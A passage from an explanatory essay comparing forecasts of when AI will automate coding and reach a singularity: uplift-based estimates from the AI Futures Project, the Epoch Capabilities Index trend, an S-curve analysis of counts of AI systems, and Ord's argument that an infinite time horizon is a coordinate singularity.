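The threshold has little effect on this date. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. The estimate of today's uplift matters more. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated 4, which is probably too high. An uplift of 4 gives September 2027, 1.2 gives May 2029 and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

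A reader of the August update questioned the whole approach, because a large speed-up of human programmers doesn't show that AI can work without them. If people still have to do some essential part of the work, removing them reduces output to zero, however productive they were. One reply was that AI would take over the work gradually, so the speed-up is a fair guide to how much is left to automate. That is reasonable if the last tasks resemble the earlier ones. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the update, had a related concern that AI's honesty and judgement might improve more slowly than its technical skill and become the bottleneck.

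In the full model, automation also speeds up progress, so the dates are earlier. According to figures a reader quoted from an AI Futures Project forecast page, Kokotajlo's uplift-method estimate has a median of October 2027 and an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031. His overall median for TED-AI was November 2028, slightly earlier than Kurzweil's 2029. Halstead was more cautious. His results from the model were a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80% to allow for unknown problems.

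Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because all three methods gave similar dates. But the authors chose the inputs for all three, and acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards results they already expected. All three methods also use the same model of how effective compute grows, so an error in that model would shift all three dates together.

The authors also compared the pace of events with *AI 2027*. In August they estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and calculated that a 75% pace would bring an Automated Coder in mid-2027. Some of the scenario's predictions for mid-2026 had failed outright, such as that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects.

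The August version also made very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely. Improvements to the training software now take effect only after a company trains a new system, a delay similar to the lag Li and colleagues studied. Research taste has an even larger influence on this stage. Lifland wrote in a comment for AI Futures Project that he assumed AI's research taste would improve at a rate of 2.1, while Kokotajlo assumed 3.0. Replacing Kokotajlo's figure with Lifland's lengthened the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

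All the August dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by regulation or a voluntary pause would not count as a failure of the forecast.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index can measure progress despite the shortage of long tasks. It combines many benchmarks on one scale, so Epoch AI can add harder tests as AI masters the old ones. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the index at 161, rising by 15 points a year.

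The group also noted that Claude Mythos Preview scored above the long-term trend for Anthropic's models. This could be the start of an acceleration, but one release is too little evidence to tell.

The AI Futures Project treats each tenfold increase in effective compute as worth a fixed number of points, so straight-line growth in this index means exponential growth in effective compute. The group also found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. Whether the same progress looks linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale, as with Elo ratings in chess.

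The straight line does not lead to a singularity, and no score on it obviously corresponds to superhuman AI. Extending the line from 161 in August 2026 at 15 points a year gives a date in early 2029 if superhuman AI requires a score of 200, and in summer 2032 if it requires 250. Nothing in the index favours one of these scores over the other.

### A slowdown predicted from counts of AI systems

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, used a very different measure and concluded that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. They counted notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and fitted the running total with a sum of S-curves, one for each wave of AI research:

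L(t) = a0 + Σ ai/[1 + e^(-(t - mi)/wi)]

For wave i, aᵢ is the number of systems it eventually adds, mᵢ is the date when it grows fastest and wᵢ sets how long it lasts. They estimate that the current wave, deep learning, grows fastest around 2024. They expect it to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental innovation. They report similar results from the number of AI papers published each year.

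The 2024 date is suspicious because the data stop in 2023, and S-curves fitted too early tend to place the inflection point near the end of the data. Jin and colleagues also argue that an S-curve fits the number of papers on large language models better than an exponential does. This is weak evidence for a slowdown. An S-curve has one more constant than an exponential and is almost identical to one when its ceiling is very high, so it can fit any data at least about as well.

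The slowdown in the count would still be hard to see in 2026. If the current wave peaked in 2024 and will be 95% complete in 2035, the number of new systems per year should now be only about 7% below its maximum. But Jin and colleagues' conclusion is about what AI will be able to do, and the evidence since 2024 counts against it. METR's time horizon has grown faster than before, and the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising by 15 points a year in August 2026.

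The number of systems can level off while each system becomes far more capable, for example because training a leading model has become too expensive for most laboratories. The condition about fundamental innovation also makes the forecast hard to refute, because anyone could call continued progress after 2040 a new wave and add another S-curve. Defenders of Kurzweil's formula can similarly explain a shortfall by saying that the next paradigm is late.

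### An infinite time horizon without unlimited intelligence

The time horizon has the opposite problem, because it can become infinite while AI is still limited. Ord compares it to the mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when a machine reaches 100% reliability.

A simple example shows how this produces a singularity. Suppose an AI system makes a fatal mistake at a constant rate of f per hour of human working time. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is e^(-ft), so its 50% time horizon is

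h = (ln 2)/f

A horizon of 16 hours corresponds to a failure rate of 4.3% an hour, and one of 167 hours to 0.4%. If engineers lower the failure rate by the same amount every month, h follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite on the day f reaches zero. Yet the last month's improvement is no larger than the first month's. (Real systems only roughly follow this rule. It would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, whereas METR found about a fifth.)

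Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, the physics term for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure and disappears with a different one. The early equations for a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that nothing becomes infinite there.

A system that never failed at the kind of task METR uses could still be bad at learning on the job, learning from a few examples or thinking creatively, because the tasks don't test these skills. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind than it could, with far less computing power. An infinite time horizon also wouldn't shorten the rounds of AI development, because the horizon measures the length of tasks, not the speed of work.

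An AI with an infinite horizon therefore wouldn't necessarily be a general human-level AI, even if Kwa and colleagues are right that a general human-level AI must have an infinite horizon. If they are right and the superexponential curve in the table is accurate, general human-level AI could arrive in November 2029 at the earliest. It could also arrive years later, when AI has learned the skills that the tasks leave out.
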